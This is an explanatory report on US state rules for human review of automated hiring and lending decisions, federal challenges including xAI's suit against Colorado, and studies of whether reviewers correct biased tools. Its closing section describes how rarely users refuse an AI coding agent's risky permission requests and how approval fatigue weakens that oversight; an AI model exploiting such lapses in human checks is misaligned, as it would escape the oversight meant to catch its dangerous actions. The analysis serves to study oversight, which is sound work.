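Employers must keep personnel records and data from automated systems for four years from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. The data include the system's inputs and outputs and anything used to customise it for that employer. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

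The regulations do not require a recruiter to write down her reasons for accepting or rejecting a score. If she doesn't, the retailer may still have Daniel's score four years later but no evidence that she considered anything else.

### Illinois, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Texas

Illinois requires employers to tell people about their use of AI, but not to have a person check it. HB 3773, in effect since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected trait. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) summarises the employer's duties as transparency and preventing discriminatory results.

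The details of the Illinois notice are unsettled. The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules on 15 May 2026 and postponed them on 2 June to consult other state agencies, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The department gave no new timetable. The statutory duty to give notice still applies.

The proposal would have covered any AI that "influences or facilitates" an employment decision, so an employer could not have avoided giving notice by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. The notice would have had to identify the tool and its vendor, the decision it influences, the data it collects and the jobs concerned. It would also have given a contact and explained the right to request an accommodation. Seyfarth's list of required items does not include a right to a human reviewer.

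New Jersey expanded disparate-impact liability in December 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green, so human approval does not help an employer there either if it leaves a tool's effects unchanged.

The Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory in April 2024 explaining that the state's existing consumer-protection, civil-rights and privacy laws apply to AI. An advisory cannot add a duty of human approval to those laws, but it indicates how her office will use them. The office later used them against the lender Earnest Operations.

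Texas's AI act is much narrower, although it also applies outside employment. It forbids developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", as the National Law Review quotes it. If a tool advanced 40% of men and 24% of women, a California employer would have to justify the tool, while under the Texas act the state would need evidence of why the employer used it.

A human reviewer can supply evidence of intent. If she notices that the software rejects older applicants and writes that this suits a "young team", her note may prove intent when the rejection rates alone could not. A Texas employer without any such record may avoid liability under the state's AI act, but applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

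| State law or document | What it prohibits or explains | Notice required? | Human approval required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's FEHA regulations | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Only in particular cases, such as withdrawing an offer over a conviction | No, but software alone may not be enough for some disabled applicants |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI with a discriminatory effect | Yes | No |
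| New Jersey's disparate-impact rules | Unjustified disparate impact | No | No |
| Massachusetts's 2024 advisory | How existing law applies to AI | No new duty | No new duty |
| Texas's AI act, for private employers | Intentional discrimination | No | No |

### Who answers when the tool is at fault

In California, an employer is liable for discrimination by its agents, and the agents can be liable too. State regulations define an agent as anyone who acts for an employer to exercise "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", such as screening applicants, including through an automated system. The California Supreme Court had already held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023) that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) if it has at least five employees.

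The California Civil Rights Council initially proposed a broader definition that would have included third parties providing services related to hiring decisions. It reasoned that employers often do not know how a vendor's system works or what biases it contains, because vendors treat this information as a trade secret. It cited a Houston school district that could not check the performance scores its vendor gave teachers.

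Waddell and colleagues note that, in the final rules, the council dropped wording that would have made developers and sellers liable for aiding discrimination merely by providing a tool. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf may still be an agent, but one whose customer runs the software and makes its own decisions has a better defence, as the arguments in *Mobley v. Workday* illustrate. The council left the wider question of developers' liability to the legislature.

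Under Colorado's ADMT Act, a tool's developer and its deployer can both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws for a decision that the tool materially influenced. The court divides fault between them.

Suppose a Denver hotel uses a vendor's software to score video interviews, and the software marks down pauses in speech. The vendor knows that this penalises people who stammer but does not tell the hotel. An applicant who stammers asks for a different test. The manager ignores the request and rejects him because of his score. He wins $100,000 for disability discrimination, and the court finds the vendor 60% at fault and the hotel 40%, so the vendor would owe $60,000 and the hotel $40,000. The ADMT Act does not make either responsible for the other's share, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may lose $60,000 unless some other law lets him collect it from the hotel.

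The vendor is liable only if the hotel used the software in a way the vendor had intended, marketed or agreed to, and the software materially influenced the decision. If the hotel had bought the software to train its receptionists and then used it to reject applicants, the hotel would be liable for that use.

Under the second condition, independent human judgment can protect the vendor more than the employer. If the manager had watched the interview, ignored the score and rejected the applicant because of his stammer, the vendor would not be liable under this provision and the hotel would be solely responsible.

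It also gives the employer conflicting incentives. The hotel would want to prove that the score did not materially influence the decision, so that it could avoid the act's duties of notice and review, but it would want to prove that the score did if it hoped to share the blame in a discrimination case. An employer that has told the attorney general that its managers decide independently will struggle to convince a court later that the software was at fault.

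An indemnity clause is a promise by one company to cover another's liability. The Colorado General Assembly made these clauses void where they would protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in discrimination. A clause can still protect a developer that gave its customer the required documentation if the customer then used the tool for a purpose the developer had not intended. Either company may also buy insurance.

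The hotel also cannot defend itself by arguing that the software made the decision, because the act expressly provides that using a tool does not excuse a violation of any other law. It also provides that complying with the act is no defence, so the hotel could send every notice on time, offer a properly trained reviewer and still be liable for discrimination.

### How Colorado will enforce notice and review

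Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, such as giving notice and offering human review. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the office must first send the company a notice and give it 60 days to do so. A company that knowingly or repeatedly breaks the act is not entitled to this cure period. The cure provisions expire on 1 January 2030.

Some violations are easier to cure than others. A lender that ignored Elena's request can assign a reviewer within the 60 days and, if she still wants the loan, approve it. An employer that has already filled the job can do less to remedy the violation. Under the act, the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible.

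A violation of the act is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which sets the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 per violation. If a company failed to notify 300 rejected applicants and each counted as one violation, it could owe up to $6 million. That is 40 times the civil penalties for the same number of violations under California's SB 947.

Whether companies fear these penalties will depend on how many cases the office can handle. The legislature gave it $46,190 for the act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work needed an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. Although the office can also use its existing staff and the act is in force for only half of that year, this is very little for a law that applies to employers, lenders, landlords and schools across the state. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office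 has filed and how many cure periods it has offered, which will help the public judge how actively it enforces the act.

### Enforcement actions in 2025 and 2026

There is no known public case from 2025 or 2026 in which a state civil-rights agency or attorney general acted against an employer because a person failed to review an automated decision properly. The nearest example is the Massachusetts settlement with Earnest Operations.

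Timing explains much of this, because Colorado's act and SB 947 do not apply yet and California's regulations are little more than a year old. Most of these laws also do not make inadequate review a violation in itself, so an agency would normally allege discrimination and use the reviewer's conduct as evidence. It could settle such a case without mentioning the reviewer.

The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that employers' reviews are adequate. Investigators in California can check these reviews years later, because an employer that rejected an applicant in October 2025 must keep the system's data until at least October 2029.

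## Federal challenges to the state laws

Colorado's ADMT Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order currently bars the state's attorney general from enforcing it. The order comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the Trump administration has joined. The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws through federal agencies and has asked Congress to override them. None of this has yet displaced any state's rules on human review.

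### How federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law takes priority over conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it can happen in three ways:

- *Express preemption.* Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, bars states from adding requirements on certain subjects, including the adverse action notices that users of consumer reports must send.
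- *Conflict preemption.* A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. If Congress forbade lenders to let employees override a credit score, a lender could not also offer the review that Colorado requires.
- *Field preemption.* Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. It has not done this for employment discrimination, since Title VII expressly preserves state laws unless they require or allow something it forbids.

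A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. An executive order, which is the president's instruction to federal agencies, cannot change the legal duties of a state or a private company unless it rests on a power from the Constitution or a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

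Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting free speech, even if the law does not conflict with any federal statute. xAI's suit makes this kind of constitutional challenge.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He also claims that Colorado's 2024 law may force AI models to produce false results in order to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups. The order set these tasks:

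| Who | Task | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No published list known |
| Commerce Department | Issue a notice denying some broadband money to states with listed laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline; no notice known |
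| FTC | Explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed a statement on 1 July; not final |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Not due until the list appears |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | None | Published a framework on 20 March |

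The threat to withhold broadband funds has so far had little force. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), the Commerce Department has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for telling states how they may use up to $21 billion left in a $42 billion programme. The delay affects states with and without AI laws, and senators of both parties have complained about it. Until the department issues its notice, Colorado would gain no money from this fund by repealing its act.

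Under the order, agencies must also consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to agree not to enforce that law while receiving the money. Such an agreement could suspend enforcement of Colorado's act without a ruling that the act is invalid. Agencies need authority from Congress to impose these conditions, so the state could challenge them in court.

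The FTC went furthest towards claiming preemption. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. The supposed conflict rests on the FTC's theory that secretly steering an AI's outputs deceives customers. But the statement also accepts that truthful disclosure may prevent the deception, in which case a company can obey both state and federal law.

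EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that state AI laws raise free-speech problems, but urged the agency to be restrained about its own authority.

The theory applies especially poorly to human review, because Colorado requires the reviewer to consider more than the score but does not require the developer to change it. If a reviewer approves Elena's car loan despite the model's score of 150, the model's output stays the same.

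### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could override the state laws by statute but has not. Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most prominent preemption bills mainly concern the companies that build AI, while most human-review duties fall on the employers, lenders and landlords that use it. A draft from June, for instance, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026).

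The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws and rules for deployers and users, so California's SB 947 and Colorado's right to human review would probably survive.

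Colorado's duties on developers are more vulnerable to federal challenge. If a court treated the information developers must give their customers as "risk transparency", a lender could still owe Elena a review but have no right to the documents its reviewer needs.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The proposal's chances in the House improve in January, when Democrats take control. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and that may be difficult when one state requires a check before a decision and another allows an appeal afterwards.

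### xAI's suit and the replacement of Colorado's 2024 act

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. It was challenging Senate Bill 24-205, the state's 2024 AI act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. That act required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which collects the court papers, counts six constitutional claims. They rest on four grounds:

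- *Free speech.* xAI regards developing a model as a form of expression. It argued that the act compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.
- *Equal protection.* The act exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this wrote discrimination into law.
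- *Interstate commerce.* xAI argued that the act regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened trade between states.
- *Due process.* It called key provisions unconstitutionally vague.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. The department argued that the 2024 act "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI". The administration makes the same objection to disparate-impact law generally.

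Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on these claims. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (the ADMT Act), on 14 May. The 2024 act had also included a right to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The new act keeps human review where commercially reasonable. Otherwise, it relies mainly on notices and documentation, and it leaves discrimination claims to the state's other laws. EPIC complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

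xAI's complaint therefore attacks a law that no longer exists. The company will have to amend it and show how the new act harms a business best known for a chatbot, not for hiring or credit software. As of 16 November, the docket listed no amended complaint. If xAI drops its equal protection claim, the Justice Department may need a new basis for taking part.

### Which violations the court order covers

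Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung issued the enforcement order on 27 April, after both sides agreed to a pause. He wrote it before the ADMT Act became law, but worded it to cover a replacement:

- *Which statute.* It covers Senate Bill 24-205 and any law replacing or amending it from the same legislative session, which includes the ADMT Act. It does not cover Colorado's anti-discrimination or privacy statutes, or any other state's law.
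- *Who must comply.* The order binds the attorney general, who may not even open an investigation.
- *Whose violations.* Jenner & Block describes the pause as protecting xAI, but the order refers to "alleged violations" without limiting them to xAI's. On its wording, it also protects employers and lenders that have nothing to do with the case.
- *Which conduct.* It covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement while the case continues.

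The last point could permanently protect companies from some cases, because the cut-off depends on when the violation happened. If the court rules on 1 March 2027 and the order stays as it is, the attorney general could never bring a case over a violation on 10 March, but could bring one over a violation on 20 March. The court can change the order, however, so a company that relies on it is taking a risk.

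xAI must file its motion within 28 days of the "final adoption" of Colorado's rules. If that means 19 November, when the attorney general adopted them, the deadline is 17 December. It could be later, since Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were not yet final. Either way, the court is unlikely to rule before the act takes effect.

In September, a federal judge in Minnesota denied a similar motion by xAI to block the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge did so mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Delay should matter less in Colorado, where the court set the timetable, but irreparable harm could be harder to show because the attorney general has agreed not to enforce the act for now.

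### What the constitutional arguments mean for human review

The free-speech argument is stronger against Colorado's notices than against its reviews, because a notice requires a company to say something, while a review requires an employee to read a file and reconsider a decision. But the Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that a state may require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden is reasonable. Telling an applicant that software scored her application seems to qualify, and federal law already requires lenders to explain refusals. A developer would have a better argument if Colorado made it describe a limitation of its software that it sincerely disputes.

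The equal protection argument has little bearing on human review. Colorado's act provides for review after an adverse outcome regardless of the applicant's race or sex, and the reviewer considers that person's own evidence. The act does not direct companies to use reviews to even out approval rates between groups.

xAI's commerce argument has a sounder factual basis. A national employer does face different tests in different states, as the retailer's recruiter did when she rejected Daniel. But the Supreme Court generally upholds a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it allowed California to ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. Human review is also easier to confine to one state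 than a change to a model, because a lender can assign reviewers to its Colorado applicants and leave its software alone.

Colorado can defend the act under its police power, the states' general authority to protect the public. States have long regulated hiring, lending and renting, and courts usually expect Congress to be clear when it means to displace such laws. But this defence does not help where Congress has been clear, and a lender could argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act expressly preempts part of Colorado's disclosure duty when a refusal is based on a consumer report. The lender's argument against human review would be weaker, since the federal provisions on adverse action notices do not cover reconsideration.

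### What a company faces during the pause

From 1 January, the act will require companies to give Coloradans notices and reviews, but the attorney general, the act's only enforcer, cannot currently penalise companies that fail to do so. The order does not affect enforcement of the FTC Act or California's ADMT rules, or discrimination suits, in which a court can still divide fault between employer and vendor.

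Decisions made during the pause can also create duties that fall due after it ends. If the court rules on 1 March, the protected period ends on 15 March. Elena's lender could miss its 5 March disclosure deadline without risking action by the attorney general. But if she asks for a review on 8 March, the lender must confirm her request by 18 March and finish the review by 22 April, and the order would not protect it if it missed either deadline.

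Two weeks is little time to train reviewers and get the necessary documents from a vendor. A company that chose to wait for the ruling might not get the act's 60-day cure period, because its violations would look deliberate.

A victory for xAI might not help other companies. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The judge might therefore bar enforcement only against xAI, and the attorney general could then pursue other companies for violations that occur more than 14 days after the ruling.

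## Whether human reviewers catch the tool's errors

The case for human review depends on reviewers correcting at least some of a tool's mistakes, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In one hiring experiment, people copied a tool's racial bias almost exactly. In another study, managers made worse hires when they overrode a test. But recruiters at a Danish job portal contacted women and men more equally than their software would have alone.

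### Two ways to get a review wrong

The FTC ordered Rite Aid to teach its employees about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output. For example, a recruiter might see a low score and reject a qualified applicant without reading his CV. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a tool's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A loan officer might, on a hunch, refuse someone whom a well-tested model has approved.

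A reviewer who avoids only one of these mistakes can leave the process worse than before. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong results corrected | Right results overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Overrides often | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 150 |
| Overrides selectively | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 78 |

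The second reviewer overrides the tool 130 times and the third only 58 times, but the second adds errors and the third removes them. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of a good review.

Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong results than she overturns right ones. If *e* is the share of results the tool gets wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of right results that she overturns, then *c* × *e* must be greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). When the tool is wrong one time in ten, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a right one, and when it is wrong one time in a hundred, more than 99 times as likely. Review is therefore less likely to improve on a more accurate tool, which also gives reviewers less practice at finding mistakes.

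This calculation gives every error equal weight. Someone concerned with applicants' rights might accept interviewing a few more unsuitable candidates if it meant fewer applicants were wrongly rejected.

### Copying a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a hiring tool favors one race. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research site and asked them to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Of these participants, 528 provided usable data. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all men with similarly strong work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers could discard answers from participants who weren't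 paying attention.

Participants did the first task without help. In the next three, they also saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI tool with no, moderate or severe racial preference. The moderate recommendations favoured white candidates at the rates real language models had in a simulation, or reversed those rates to favour the other group.

Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, they always chose two from one group and one from the other. Without a tool, they favoured the white candidates in 49% of choices for high-paid jobs, which is close to an even split. With a tool that always recommended the white candidates, they did so 90% of the time. Those figures imply the following selection rates for high-paid jobs:

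| Recommendations | White candidates picked | Other candidates picked | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| No racial preference | 74% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severely favour white candidates | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Severely favour the other group | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

Even the tool's moderate bias pushed the ratio below the four-fifths threshold, although the same people had treated the groups equally without the tool. Their choices differed significantly from the tool's only when its bias was severe, and then they reduced the bias only slightly.

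Distrusting the tool gave participants only limited protection from its bias. When severely biased recommendations favoured non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who rated the recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias because they expected it.

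The main limit of this experiment is that the four candidates were equally good, so nothing in a CV could show a participant that the recommendation was wrong. Following it also did not produce a worse hire. The only sign of bias was the race of the recommended candidates, and each participant saw just two biased lists. The experiment shows how easily a tool can influence a close choice, but not whether people would notice that it had rejected a much better candidate.

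Close choices are common in hiring, and a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time can't easily see which way a tool has been swaying their decisions. The researchers dropped about a third of the completed tasks because participants had picked the unqualified candidate or because some of the recommendations contained an error.

### Overriding good advice

Professionals can make the opposite mistake. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

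The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers trained models on the results. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if that person had performed well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third used a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was.

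Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the model, whether they had the fair one or the discriminatory one. But they chose the applicant it preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it gave the two applicants clearly different grades. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stresses that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both are right. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A tool that people usually ignore can still change the outcome for a whole group if it pushes many decisions slightly in the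 same direction.

German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones. Neither model changed how much these preferences influenced their decisions.

The task was artificial because each applicant appeared only as a short table of traits, such as age, income and an interview score. A recruiter might reasonably doubt that income predicts how fast someone adds numbers. The researchers also did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, so the models may have been less accurate than they appeared.

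Earlier evidence from real hiring supports the same conclusion. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They encouraged managers to use the test but let them hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

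Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants. This suggests that managers were not making exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test's introduction. Turnover mattered to these employers because half of all workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The researchers found no sign that the managers were accepting shorter tenure in return for higher productivity. The test itself seems to have helped, and an earlier draft by Hoffman and colleagues estimated that it increased job tenure by about 15%.

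The companies' data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would look as if she had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to account for this and for pools in which the green applicants happened to be weak. Their result is also an average across managers, so some exceptions were probably right. They measured how long people stayed, which does not settle whether the test was fair, because a test can predict tenure well and still screen out a protected group.

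People also resist software's advice in other fields. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which people gave AI predictions too little weight when reading medical scans and checking facts, and others in which judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations.

### When recruiters improved on the tool

Recruiters did better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters there handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software suggested 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use or skip the list, then search the database themselves, and were supposed to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy.

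The researchers divided the rate at which women in the database were contacted by the rate for men:

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.70 |
| Found by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Chosen by recruiters from the list | 0.79 |
| Found by recruiters' own searches after they used the list | 0.88 |
| All those contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.85 |

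The recruiters narrowed the software's gender gap. When they used the list, the ratio also rose with the attention a candidate received, from 0.73 for everyone whose entry they saw to 0.78 for those whose CV they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. The search results hid names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters could not simply have counted men and women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from earlier recruiters, who could see those details.

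The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard the vacancy looked to fill. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore reflect differences between the vacancies rather than a benefit from the list. The comparison with the software's top picks is more reliable because it covers the same vacancies. Where recruiters used the list, those picks had a ratio of 0.71. But the study does not show that the recruiters corrected mistakes, because it compares women and men across the whole database rather than among people qualified for each job, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired. More equal lists did not, however, bring fewer positive replies from candidates. Kaya works for Jobindex.

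The recruiters may have done better than the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues because they could look beyond the software's suggestions and find people it had ranked low. The participants could only choose among the five CVs they were shown.

In another arrangement, the software gathers the evidence and a person makes the decision. Jabarian and Henkel tested this with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, reports that 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a person, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the results of a standard test, and decided whether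 to offer the job.

Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% received job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 17% more likely to get a job and still hold it after 30 days. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

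The recruiters gave applicants interviewed by AI higher interview scores, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding. They also took about twice as long to review the notes of an AI interview, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

This experiment cannot show whether reviewers catch a tool's errors, because the AI interviewed applicants but never recommended any. Recruiters in the comparison group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, which may have affected their scores. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company. He told Chicago Booth, his business school, that AI interviewers probably suit high-volume, structured roles best.

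### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, ask the user's permission before a risky step such as deleting files. The most detailed public figures on these approvals are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from the company's programming agent.

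That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because if 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, which would not run.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the checker would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

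Users respond differently when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of those plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to do. But many of these users may have wanted something different, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch errors.

Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

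Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own checker, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The exact figures would not apply to hiring or lending. A programmer can often recognise a dangerous command from its text, but a recruiter may need to read a whole application to see that a score is wrong. The fall from 17% to 5% is more relevant, because a recruiter confirming hundreds of automated rejections does similarly repetitive work.

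### What changed the results

These studies say more about some working conditions than others:

- *Workload.* The drop in refusals during Anthropic's sessions is the most direct evidence that people check less carefully as approvals pile up. Ben Green, a public-policy professor at the University of Michigan, has likewise blamed tight schedules and large numbers of cases for weak oversight, as Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports.
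- *Time.* Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender ratios varied from month to month, but they did not test it. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone four minutes, so their results do not show whether ten would have helped.
- *Training.* Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that measures unconscious associations, before they screened candidates. They went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Their scores on the test did not predict their choices, so a simple reminder about bias might work as well.
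- *Experience.* Experienced reviewers are not always better. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, a pattern he called "falling asleep at the wheel".
- *Judging before seeing the score.* Wilson's participants treated the groups equally when they had no recommendations, which is a reason to have reviewers record a view first. But none of these experiments compared the two orders on the same case, and the most equal results at Jobindex came from searches that recruiters made after using the software's list.
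- *Explanations.* The professionals in Italy and Germany could see how each trait had affected the model's grade, and still seldom followed it. Wilson and colleagues cite other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only some kinds did, and they were more useful for difficult tasks.
- *Accountability.* Paying the professionals for good choices did not get them to follow good advice. In later interviews, they told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A reviewer who answers only to her employer may therefore do little to protect applicants from a bias that suits the employer.
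- *Feedback and guidance.* The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override it.

The evidence is strongest on workload and weakest on judging first, although Colorado's presumption gives employers a reason to try it.

### Whether the findings apply to paid reviewers

Professional reviewers have some advantages over people in experiments. Wilson's participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and never met a candidate. A recruiter knows the job, can call an applicant, and may have to work with the person she hires. Over months, she can also learn that a tool handles career gaps badly.

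But a job also brings targets, boredom and pressure from managers. The Rite Aid employees who acted on implausible alerts were at work, and so were the managers whose exceptions were associated with worse hires. Errors may also be rarer in real work than in experiments. Each of Wilson's participants saw three recommendation lists, two of them biased, whereas a reviewer of a good tool might see dozens of correct results before a wrong one. So experiments may overstate, as well as understate, how often paid reviewers catch errors.

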